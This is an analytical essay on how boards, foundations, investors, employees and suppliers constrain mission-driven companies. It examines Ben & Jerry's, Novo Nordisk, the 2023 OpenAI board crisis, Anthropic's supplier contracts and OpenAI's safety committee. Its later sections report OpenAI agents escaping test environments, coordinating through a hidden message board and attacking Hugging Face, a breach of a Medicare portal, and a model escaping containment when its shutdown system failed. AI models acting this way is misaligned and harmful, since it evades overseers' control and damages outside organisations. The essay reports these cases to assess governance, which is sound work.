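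Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors went beyond their mission, which the company's articles describe as "nonpartisan". But the same passage commits the company to trying to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", which could cover almost any political cause. Such broad wording supports their argument that these missions are too vague to constrain guardians, though it weakens their claim that this board clearly broke its own rules.

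The directors' decision backfired. If they had done nothing, Zinger would probably have kept selling the ice cream under renewed licenses, which might one day have ended. Instead, Zinger gained a permanent right to sell it, because Unilever could transfer the rights over the directors' objection. Directors with full control of the trademark could have let the license expire. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

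The directors' seats were also less secure than the documents suggested. Fried and Reiter describe the directors as fully insulated from investors, but within about two months of the separation, Magnum had removed them all by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter respond that the legality of this was disputed and that everyone, including Unilever, had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. The August ruling, which came after their paper, makes the protection look even weaker.

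The board could start an expensive fight but lacked the power to win it. With less power, the directors might never have made the announcement, and with more, they could have carried out what they announced. The case therefore supports Fried and Reiter's warning to investors better than it supports their conclusion that guardians with more power are a greater danger to their own mission.

### What a right of removal takes away

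Suppose a guardian's decision would cost investors *L*, while removing the guardian would cost them *R* in bad publicity, legal fees and attention from the government. Investors who care only about money will remove the guardian when

*L* > *R*

A guardian who wants to stay will therefore insist only on decisions that cost investors less than *R*. If *R* is $5 billion, the guardian can demand a delay that costs $2 billion but cannot block a product worth $50 billion, even if the guardian is right about the product. Harm to the public changes this only if investors expect to bear some of it or be blamed for it.

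Fried and Reiter expect investors to hold back when humanity really is at risk, partly because they would fear criticism or government intervention. A real danger therefore raises *R*. It may also lower *L*, since a dangerous product could ruin the company. But investors must first believe the warning, and disputes are most likely when the guardians see a serious danger and the investors do not. In those disputes, the right removes the guardians' power when someone might want them to use it.

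How much power the guardians lose depends on who can remove them. At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever was the only shareholder, so a right of removal would have given it ordinary control of the board. It could have dismissed the directors before the 2021 announcement, but also in 2008, when they defended the Waterbury factory. If removal requires the votes of 85% of the shares, any group with more than 15% can block it.

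Fried and Reiter accept that a right to remove guardians makes the guardians more likely to do too little. They say they do not know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society, so their case for removal rests mainly on protecting investors. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement was still untested.

### Foundations that own the votes

Danish companies provide much more evidence about self-appointing boards. Many Danish founders have given control of their companies to a foundation, a nonprofit with no owners. Carlsberg, the brewer, and Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, both have outside shareholders who cannot replace the foundation's board. Unlike the directors of Ben & Jerry's, these foundations own controlling shares in their companies.

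Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has found little sign that foundation-owned companies do badly, as they should if controllers need investors to discipline them. Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than other listed companies on profitability, share returns and Tobin's q. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies survived longer than others, borrowed less and changed owners and managers less often. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment.

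Founders with stable, profitable businesses may be the most willing to give them to a foundation, which could partly explain why foundation-owned companies survive longer. These companies also replace managers less often, which could reflect patience or a failure to remove bad managers. Still, the evidence makes it hard to blame the collapse at Ben & Jerry's simply on directors choosing their own successors.

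The design of the foundation also seems to matter. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) found that Danish foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation was more distant from the company's managers, for example when different people sat on the two boards. The foundation's directors may then judge the company more as an owner would.

These studies provide little evidence about missions that require giving up profits. Novo Nordisk's foundation pays for medical research and humanitarian work with money from the company, so it usually gains when other shareholders do. The OpenAI Foundation also benefits from its company's profits, but its mission could require it to stop a profitable product. A charity that depends on profits can still disagree with investors. Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company in 2002 and gave up after local opposition and a court challenge. Jonathan Klick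 and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated that abandoning the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

In 2025, Novo Nordisk's foundation used its votes to replace much of the company's board. Through its investment company, it held about 28% of the equity and 77% of the votes. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to its US rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half in a little over a year. The directors wanted to keep more of the existing members than the foundation did. On 21 October the company announced that the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would leave, and on 14 November shareholders elected the foundation's candidates. The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, was a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk and also chaired the foundation, which reduced the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen had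 linked to better performance.

Because both sides had stated what they wanted, this case is unusually clear evidence that a self-appointing body with enough votes can get its way. The foundation did so just over three weeks after the announcement, whereas the second lawsuit by the former directors of Ben & Jerry's has been in court for two years. But the foundation acted because it thought the board had responded too slowly to the US market, a commercial reason that other investors could share.

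## How investors and staff without votes can overrule a board

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had as much formal power over OpenAI as Novo Nordisk's foundation had over Novo Nordisk in 2025. The directors chose their own successors, and no investor or employee could vote them out. They dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November, and by the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back. Investors and employees were able to overrule the board because OpenAI could not run without their money, computers and labor.

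### The dismissal

Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman: Helen Toner, a policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The board removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. The announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples.

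Most of what is known about the directors' reasons came out later. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct that he had sent to the independent directors. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost, McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist investor pressure but depended on executives keeping the board informed. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the directors had come to doubt that they could "trust what the CEO was telling us".

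### What Microsoft could offer and withhold

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, but it had no seat on the board, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of Altman's dismissal. By the next day Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman's team, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Late on Sunday Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, which also offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. In Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he says he wanted to keep them from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

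A threat to resign carries more weight when the staff have somewhere to go. Researchers who quit an AI company would normally need months to raise money, rent computers and train a new model. Microsoft already ran the computers OpenAI used and had a license to its technology, so a team there could have kept building on existing models. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage. She also said the job offers had changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. If the whole staff rebuilt OpenAI inside Microsoft, the nonprofit would have no say over what they built.

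Microsoft could also have put pressure on OpenAI directly. According to press reports that week, Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of the $10 billion it promised in early 2023, and much of the rest would come as computing credits. There is no public evidence that it threatened to withhold the remaining money or credits, but the directors knew without a threat that OpenAI was using Microsoft's computers. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) said Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. At the trial, he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to Law360's *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*.

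### The employees' letter and their shares

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed three days after voting to dismiss Altman and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy some of these units at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An engineer who had planned to sell $2 million of units could have lost it all if OpenAI collapsed. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, promised to match employees' compensation, but he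 did not say how he would value units in a company that everyone had left. Most employees would have been best off if Altman returned and the sale went ahead, and both happened.

This does not prove that they signed for the money. Many admired Altman, the board had told them almost nothing, and signing carried little risk once hundreds of colleagues had done it. More than nine in ten signed, so comparing the signing rates of people with large holdings and recent hires with small ones would be of little help in determining whether money was the motive.

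Anthropic's staff would have more to lose from a similar walkout. The company has created a class of voting stock for employees, who lose it and their votes if they join a competitor, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

### Investors' threats

OpenAI's other investors had fewer ways to pressure the board. The press reported that venture capital firms pushed for Altman's return, considered suing the directors and hoped Microsoft would withhold computing credits. A lawsuit would have been hard to win because OpenAI's legal agreements put its mission ahead of profit and advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". No investor is known to have sued the directors.

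Even a weak lawsuit can worry a director who might spend years defending against it. But these investors probably had more influence through the employees, because Thrive and its partners would decide whether to go ahead with the purchase. Investors with no vote could therefore give hundreds of employees a financial reason to want the chief executive back.

### The terms of Altman's return

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined. But the departing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

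Nadella called for changes to OpenAI's governance on 20 November, according to *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023). Nine days later, *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023) cited reports that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would get a seat on the enlarged board. Microsoft got only a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

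Microsoft had already influenced the choice of directors, though. In messages shown at the trial, Nadella objected to two candidates, the former Google executive Diane Greene and the investor Bing Gordon. He testified that both had ties to Microsoft's AI competitors, GeekWire reported. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, whom he had suggested, joined in March 2024. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones.

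Microsoft's preferences were on record before the appointments, which is stronger evidence of influence than most cases provide. The messages do not show that the directors had wanted Greene or Gordon, which would have made the evidence stronger. Nadella said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he did not see safety as the problem. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

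OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker notes. It found that the board had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

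McCauley's testimony makes trust and safety look harder to separate. She described an executive who resisted oversight and could not be relied on to tell the truth. A board depends on its executives to report whether a model has passed its safety tests, so if directors stop believing the chief executive, they can't oversee safety, even when they have no complaint about a particular model.

### Why the directors lost

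In practice, the directors may have lacked the power that OpenAI's legal documents gave them. They could choose a chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for that person or replace Microsoft's computers within a week. Toner's testimony supports this explanation, and so does the behavior of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo, and she later testified that Altman had told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she and Sutskever, who knew the case against Altman better than most, both signed the letter asking for his return, so publishing the memo might not have saved the board.

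Others think that the board had enough power but used it badly. The directors did not warn Microsoft, their most important partner, and they replaced Murati as interim chief executive after two days. Gioino quotes Fried, the critic of mission guardians, as saying that the directors achieved "the exact opposite of their mission", since Altman stayed and most of them left. A more careful board might have found a permanent successor and won Microsoft's support first. But the directors had kept the plan secret because anyone else who knew of it could have told Altman, who would then have had time to organize his supporters.

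The board might also have won if it had explained itself. Nadella said he couldn't get a clear answer about why Altman had gone. Emmett Shear, whom the board had chosen as the second interim chief executive, reportedly threatened to leave unless the directors documented their reasons. Murati and Sutskever signed the letter on Monday, when the company was already close to collapse, so their signatures are weak evidence of what hundreds of less informed employees would have done on Friday if the board had given them specific examples.

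Several kinds of evidence could help separate these explanations. Signing times would show whether support for the letter grew after Microsoft's offer or had already formed over the weekend. The directors' messages and legal advice might show whether they considered releasing the memo and why they didn't. Microsoft's records could show what it planned to do with OpenAI's computing supply if the board held out. Employees could say whether they would have signed after reading the memo, although their memories would by now be affected by the outcome. If another well-prepared board fully explained a dismissal and still lost, that would be strong evidence that such boards lack power.

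On the present evidence, the board's dependence on Microsoft and the staff probably mattered most. It left the board little room for error, and the directors made serious errors. A clear explanation on the first day might have kept part of the staff, but Microsoft would still have had the license, the computers and a strong reason to hire everyone else.

### Funding that depends on a change of structure

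In 2023, the pressure built up over a few days, largely through offers and threats. Investors can also write their demands into a contract years in advance. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, investors reportedly gained the right to ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

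The nonprofit's directors could still refuse to restructure, but refusing would have cost the company up to $20 billion, and SoftBank could impose that cost without any votes. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment by the end of December.

SoftBank's condition did not decide everything about the new structure. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SoftBank paid anyway. Investors got shares with no cap on their returns, which were very valuable to them regardless of who chose the directors.

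OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, because the companies' existing contracts gave Microsoft a large claim on future profits. Microsoft received about 27% of the company in the restructuring, slightly more than the nonprofit's share. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products now runs to 2032 and covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

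Later amendments loosened the relationship further by making Microsoft's license non-exclusive and letting OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider, according to GeekWire. OpenAI's directors would therefore depend less on Microsoft in another crisis than they did in 2023. But if the staff threatened to leave again, Microsoft could still offer them jobs, and it would have a license to much of the technology they had been working on.

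### Anthropic's suppliers and their contracts

Anthropic depends on several large technology companies instead of one. Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply it with computing power, own shares in it and sell competing AI models. According to Anthropic's filing, the holders of its Class N stock are mainly "strategic business partners". That stock has no votes, so these companies can't use it to elect directors, but they have negotiated other rights by contract. The table lists the main terms described by Rijo and by Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

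| Company | What it provides | Terms that could affect Anthropic's decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Computing; up to $20 billion in further funding as of the October filing | Can defer funding tied to targets for the previous twelve months' revenue |
| Amazon | Computing; up to $15 billion in further funding | Releases $5 billion at a time as Anthropic meets computing-capacity milestones |
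| Microsoft | Computing | Anthropic owes at least $44.9 billion by May 2033, however much it uses |
| Broadcom | Leased equipment; up to $42 billion in credit for the rent | Charges 9% interest, or 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period" |
| SpaceX | Computing worth up to $120.5 billion | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |

Google's terms are the most direct reward for growth. If Anthropic's board delayed a model and revenue then fell short of a target, Google could postpone a payment without expressing a view about the delay. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, but the amounts are blacked out in the public version of the contract, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing one.

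The contracts also cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps do little to protect Anthropic from an investor that wants more. Amazon held 14.6% after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). It also held $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic that had not converted into shares earlier because of the cap. When such loans came due, Amazon could collect by reducing what it owed Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

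Anthropic can use Broadcom's credit only to pay rent to Broadcom. Unpaid interest is added to the debt every quarter. In a year, $10 billion of notes would grow to about $10.93 billion at 9% and $11.36 billion at 13%, a difference of roughly $430 million. The extra interest gives Anthropic a reason to avoid a breach, but it has little to do with which models the company releases.

The minimum payments could matter more than any of these conditions. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that Anthropic must spend at least $269.4 billion with the three suppliers combined. It can end those agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic would owe the minimum even if it postponed a product and customers weren't using the computers, whereas a company that pays for computers by the hour would save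 money by postponing.

Zinner cautions that having these rights does not mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A supplier can also have conflicting interests. Google gains from Anthropic's growth through its shares and computing contracts, but a delay at Anthropic could help Google sell its own Gemini models.

### What a delay would cost

Anthropic's finances give a rough sense of what its directors would have to weigh. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the company's revenue at $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up $5.40 billion from the second. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

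Suppose Anthropic's revenue would rise by another $5.4 billion next quarter, with all of the growth coming from a new model, but the board holds the model back for three months of safety testing. Anthropic would lose $5.4 billion in sales. It would save some of the fees it pays cloud companies for selling Claude, but little of the cost of the computing it has committed to buy. Most of the $5.4 billion would therefore come out of its operating result.

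A longer delay costs disproportionately more. If revenue stood still for a year instead of rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, the shortfall would be

$5.4 billion × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = $54 billion

The delay is four times as long but costs ten times as much. Even a three-month delay would leave Anthropic $5.4 billion behind in every later quarter unless it caught up.

These estimates are probably too high in one respect, because existing models would also bring in new customers. If only half of the growth depended on the new model, the losses would be $2.7 billion and $27 billion. The estimates could instead be too low if customers moved to a rival and never came back. Neither estimate includes the possible benefit of the testing, such as avoiding an accident that would cost Anthropic far more than the delay.

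Anthropic could survive any of these losses. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash and investments at about $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion of the money it raised. A three-month delay would use up roughly 2% of the combined $248 billion, and a year's delay about 22%. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, but even if its revenue stayed flat, it would take in about $68 billion over that period. Directors who refused to delay a dangerous model could not plausibly say that a delay would make the company run out of money.

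### Cash reserves and a stock market listing

Investors whose only power is to withhold further money have less influence the more cash a company already has. When Anthropic listed, Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which reduced the amount it could still be asked to provide from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic now has the money from that purchase whatever happens to its revenue. The remaining $10 billion is still conditional, but it is small compared with what the company raised from everyone else.

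It takes time to turn money into computing capacity, though. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on computing growth at leading AI companies. If so, a supplier with working data centers may have more leverage than an investor with cash. SpaceX, which also develops rival models, has two agreements with Anthropic that are due to provide about $3.1 billion of computing a month in total, and it could give notice on one of them from January 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that this date is nine months before Anthropic expects to make most of the payments on $213.8 billion of other arrangements that are conditional or can be cancelled.

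SpaceX would have a lot to lose as well. An unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. Microsoft was in a similar position in 2023 because its own products depended on OpenAI's models. It could risk OpenAI's collapse because it had a license to the technology and hoped to hire the staff. SpaceX has no comparable way to replace Anthropic's payments.

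A public listing also changes how shareholders can apply pressure. People who buy shares on the stock market can sell them but can't demand their money back from Anthropic, and the founders can outvote them on general matters. The company has less need for private funding rounds in which a large investor can insist on a new structure. But after a listing, employees can see how the share price responds to the board's decisions. If the board announced a delay and the shares fell by a tenth, employees would know within minutes how much it had cost them.

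Employees at a listed company can eventually sell their shares on the stock market, so a crisis would not threaten one particular sale to a private buyer, as it did the OpenAI employees' sale to Thrive. But employees who have already sold their shares can afford to leave. Employees' power over the board therefore depends partly on how much stock they have yet to earn and whether a competitor would replace it.

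The pressure may be greatest just before a company goes public, when it still needs investors to accept its structure. Adam Neumann gave up some of his votes at WeWork at this stage. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed to go public, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the terms of their October 2025 agreement.

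## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to stop a release

If OpenAI asks the attorneys general to change their agreement, one term that could change is the power of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to stop a release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit parent, and the committee's chair has testified that it formally requested two delays. OpenAI made bigger safety decisions in the second half of 2026, when it paused training and shelved a model it had planned to release, but the committee's part in them is not public.

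### The terms of the restructuring

When OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, the Foundation's 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation's 26% stake has probably shrunk since then. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, calculates that the stake would be about 22% if all of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 paid for new shares. A smaller stake does not reduce the Foundation's control, because its power over the company's directors comes from a special class of stock, Class N.

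The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the detailed terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly identical conditions. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public purpose, sell itself or its material assets, or, with limited exceptions, create other shares that vote for directors. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which directors of a public benefit corporation must normally weigh.

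This rule also covers every decision that members of the SSC make in that role, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025. If the committee demands a delay, the company's directors cannot refuse because it would cost investors too much. They could still argue that a quick release serves the mission, because revenue pays for safety research or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. A director who mainly cares about profit could make the same argument, and a court would find it hard to tell which motive was behind it.

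The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

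OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as safety and security. A narrow definition might cover little more than the final check before a release, while a broad one could include a training run or a military contract. The committee is expressly allowed to halt only releases, although the worst incidents of 2026 involved models OpenAI had not released. It also oversees "model development", so it can probably demand changes to training, but the memorandum does not expressly let it stop a training run.

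### How a release decision reaches the committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. The framework sets two levels of concern, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

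The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and management can approve or reject the recommendation. According to Stokel-Walker, Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions and can require more safeguards or halt the release after Altman has approved it.

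The committee can also slow a release without ordering a delay. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that requests for more data before the committee's "final review" delayed a model. His testimony suggests the committee examines important models before release, although OpenAI has not said publicly whether every release needs its approval.

The committee may matter most for models that only OpenAI's staff use. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes its older *Preparedness Framework* as still the basis of its approach. Not For Private Gain notes that the new framework applies largely to models released outside the company and leaves out the older one's commitment to stop development at the Critical level. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new framework, but some of the stricter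 internal rules appear only in the old one, so the committee may be the main body able to hold management to them.

### Nine directors on two boards

The Foundation's board has 11 members. Nine of them also sit on the company's board: Altman, Bret Taylor (who chairs both), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. The other two, Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sit only on the Foundation's board and attend the company's board meetings as observers without a vote.

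OpenAI says the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's board avoids "fragmented governance". Most of the Foundation's directors now hear whatever the company's board hears, which is one advantage over the arrangement that failed in 2023, when the nonprofit's directors came to doubt that Altman was keeping them informed. But if the company's board approves a plan, the Foundation can overrule it only if some of the same people change their minds.

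Most members of OpenAI's safety committee probably also sit on the company's board. When OpenAI removed Altman from the committee in September 2024 and made Kolter its chair, the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If Christiano's arrival is the only change since then, three of the five members are also on the board and could outvote the other two.

Many directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six out of ten directors with commercial ties to the company or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company Quora is a large customer, as are the banks Nubank, which Vélez runs, and BNY, which Vince runs. Customers usually want better models sooner, but these ties don't prove that any director put business interests ahead of the mission. Nonprofit law scholar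 Ellen Aprill thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals did, but she worries about directors who serve on both boards. She told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The Foundation's directors choose their own successors and the committee's members, so investors can't vote anyone off the committee. But the nine directors who sit on both boards could, since six votes make a majority on an 11-member board. The memorandum named Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but did not guarantee that he would stay. Members of Facebook's privacy committee had stronger protection, since removing one took a supermajority.

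The committee's power to stop a release is better protected than its members' seats. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and must promptly send the office any material amendment to the approval contract. These duties do not give the attorney general a veto, but under the memorandum the committee "will continue to have" its power to stop a release, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. The Foundation would therefore find it much easier to appoint less demanding members than to abolish the power.

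### Paul Christiano's appointment

The memorandum required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. In *Our structure*, OpenAI said that an existing director would leave the company's board to meet this requirement, but on 9 September it appointed Christiano from outside instead. As a result, nine of the ten existing directors remained on both boards, rather than eight.

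Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback and worked at OpenAI until 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce it substantially if it responded well, and he found the other committee members and OpenAI's leaders willing to take the problem seriously. He also said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

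The timing of the appointment gives reason for suspicion, because California's attorney general had just begun investigating the July attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. A day after the appointment, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley was opening an inquiry and had called OpenAI's handling of the attack "reckless". The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the restructuring, describes the appointment as looking more like public relations than proactive governance. However, the agreement required only another director who served the Foundation alone. OpenAI could have chosen another bank executive, but it chose someone who had said publicly that developers should slow down when necessary.

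Christiano can ask questions that a director without technical training might not think of, and his resignation would attract a lot of attention. He still has only one vote on the committee and one of 11 on the Foundation's board. He wrote that people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can't verify how the committee votes.

### What the committee has to be told

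As chair, Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must receive all the information the directors regularly get, along with anything else they are given about safety and security. He isn't entitled to information the directors haven't received.

This limit could have mattered in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's models escaped their isolated computers during tests of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models first left messages for one another on an internal server on 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access late that month, but the leaders who dealt with a server failure in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed the server and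 let the tests resume.

Agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's security systems raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's technical report and an independent investigation, says that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through the unauthorized channel and about 700 took part in the attack.

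OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, so the main delay was in noticing what its agents had done. The warning signs had not reached the leaders responsible for responding, so even a chair who received every board paper might have learned nothing in May or June. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about this or the earlier escapes.

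Other incidents took much longer to become public. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In June one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Either the committee knew in June and failed to secure prompt disclosure, or it did not know and could not oversee the response. OpenAI has since adopted a process for disclosing such incidents.

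### Staff to carry out an order

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any staff oversee the company full-time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give out grants and run its operations. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

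Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore have its own engineers examine a model or search its test records. If it has no such engineers, that is probably because the Foundation's directors have not insisted on them.

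A halt order would require much less of OpenAI's employees than Altman's dismissal did in 2023, because they would have to hold back one product but would keep their jobs and their chief executive. If management ignored the order, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, although the nine directors who sit on both boards would have to remove themselves from the company's board. The attorneys general could also go to court.

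Stopping a training run takes a working shutdown system as well as authority. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering, and a system meant to shut it down failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that it had since built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

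### Who made the decisions of 2026

| Decision | Stated reason | Committee's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two delayed releases, before mid-May | Not public | Formally requested both |
| Review of the Hugging Face incident, from July | Attack by OpenAI's agents | Oversaw the review, according to OpenAI |
| Two-week pause in some training, by 18 August | The attack, and a new model's hacking ability | Not public |
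| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Not public |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | Not public |
| Stricter rules for training and release, published in November | Risks from more capable models | Not public |

Delays to model releases are the only decisions known to have started with the committee. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, otherwise critical of OpenAI, calls this encouraging. The committee did constrain management if management was ready to release the models and then waited.

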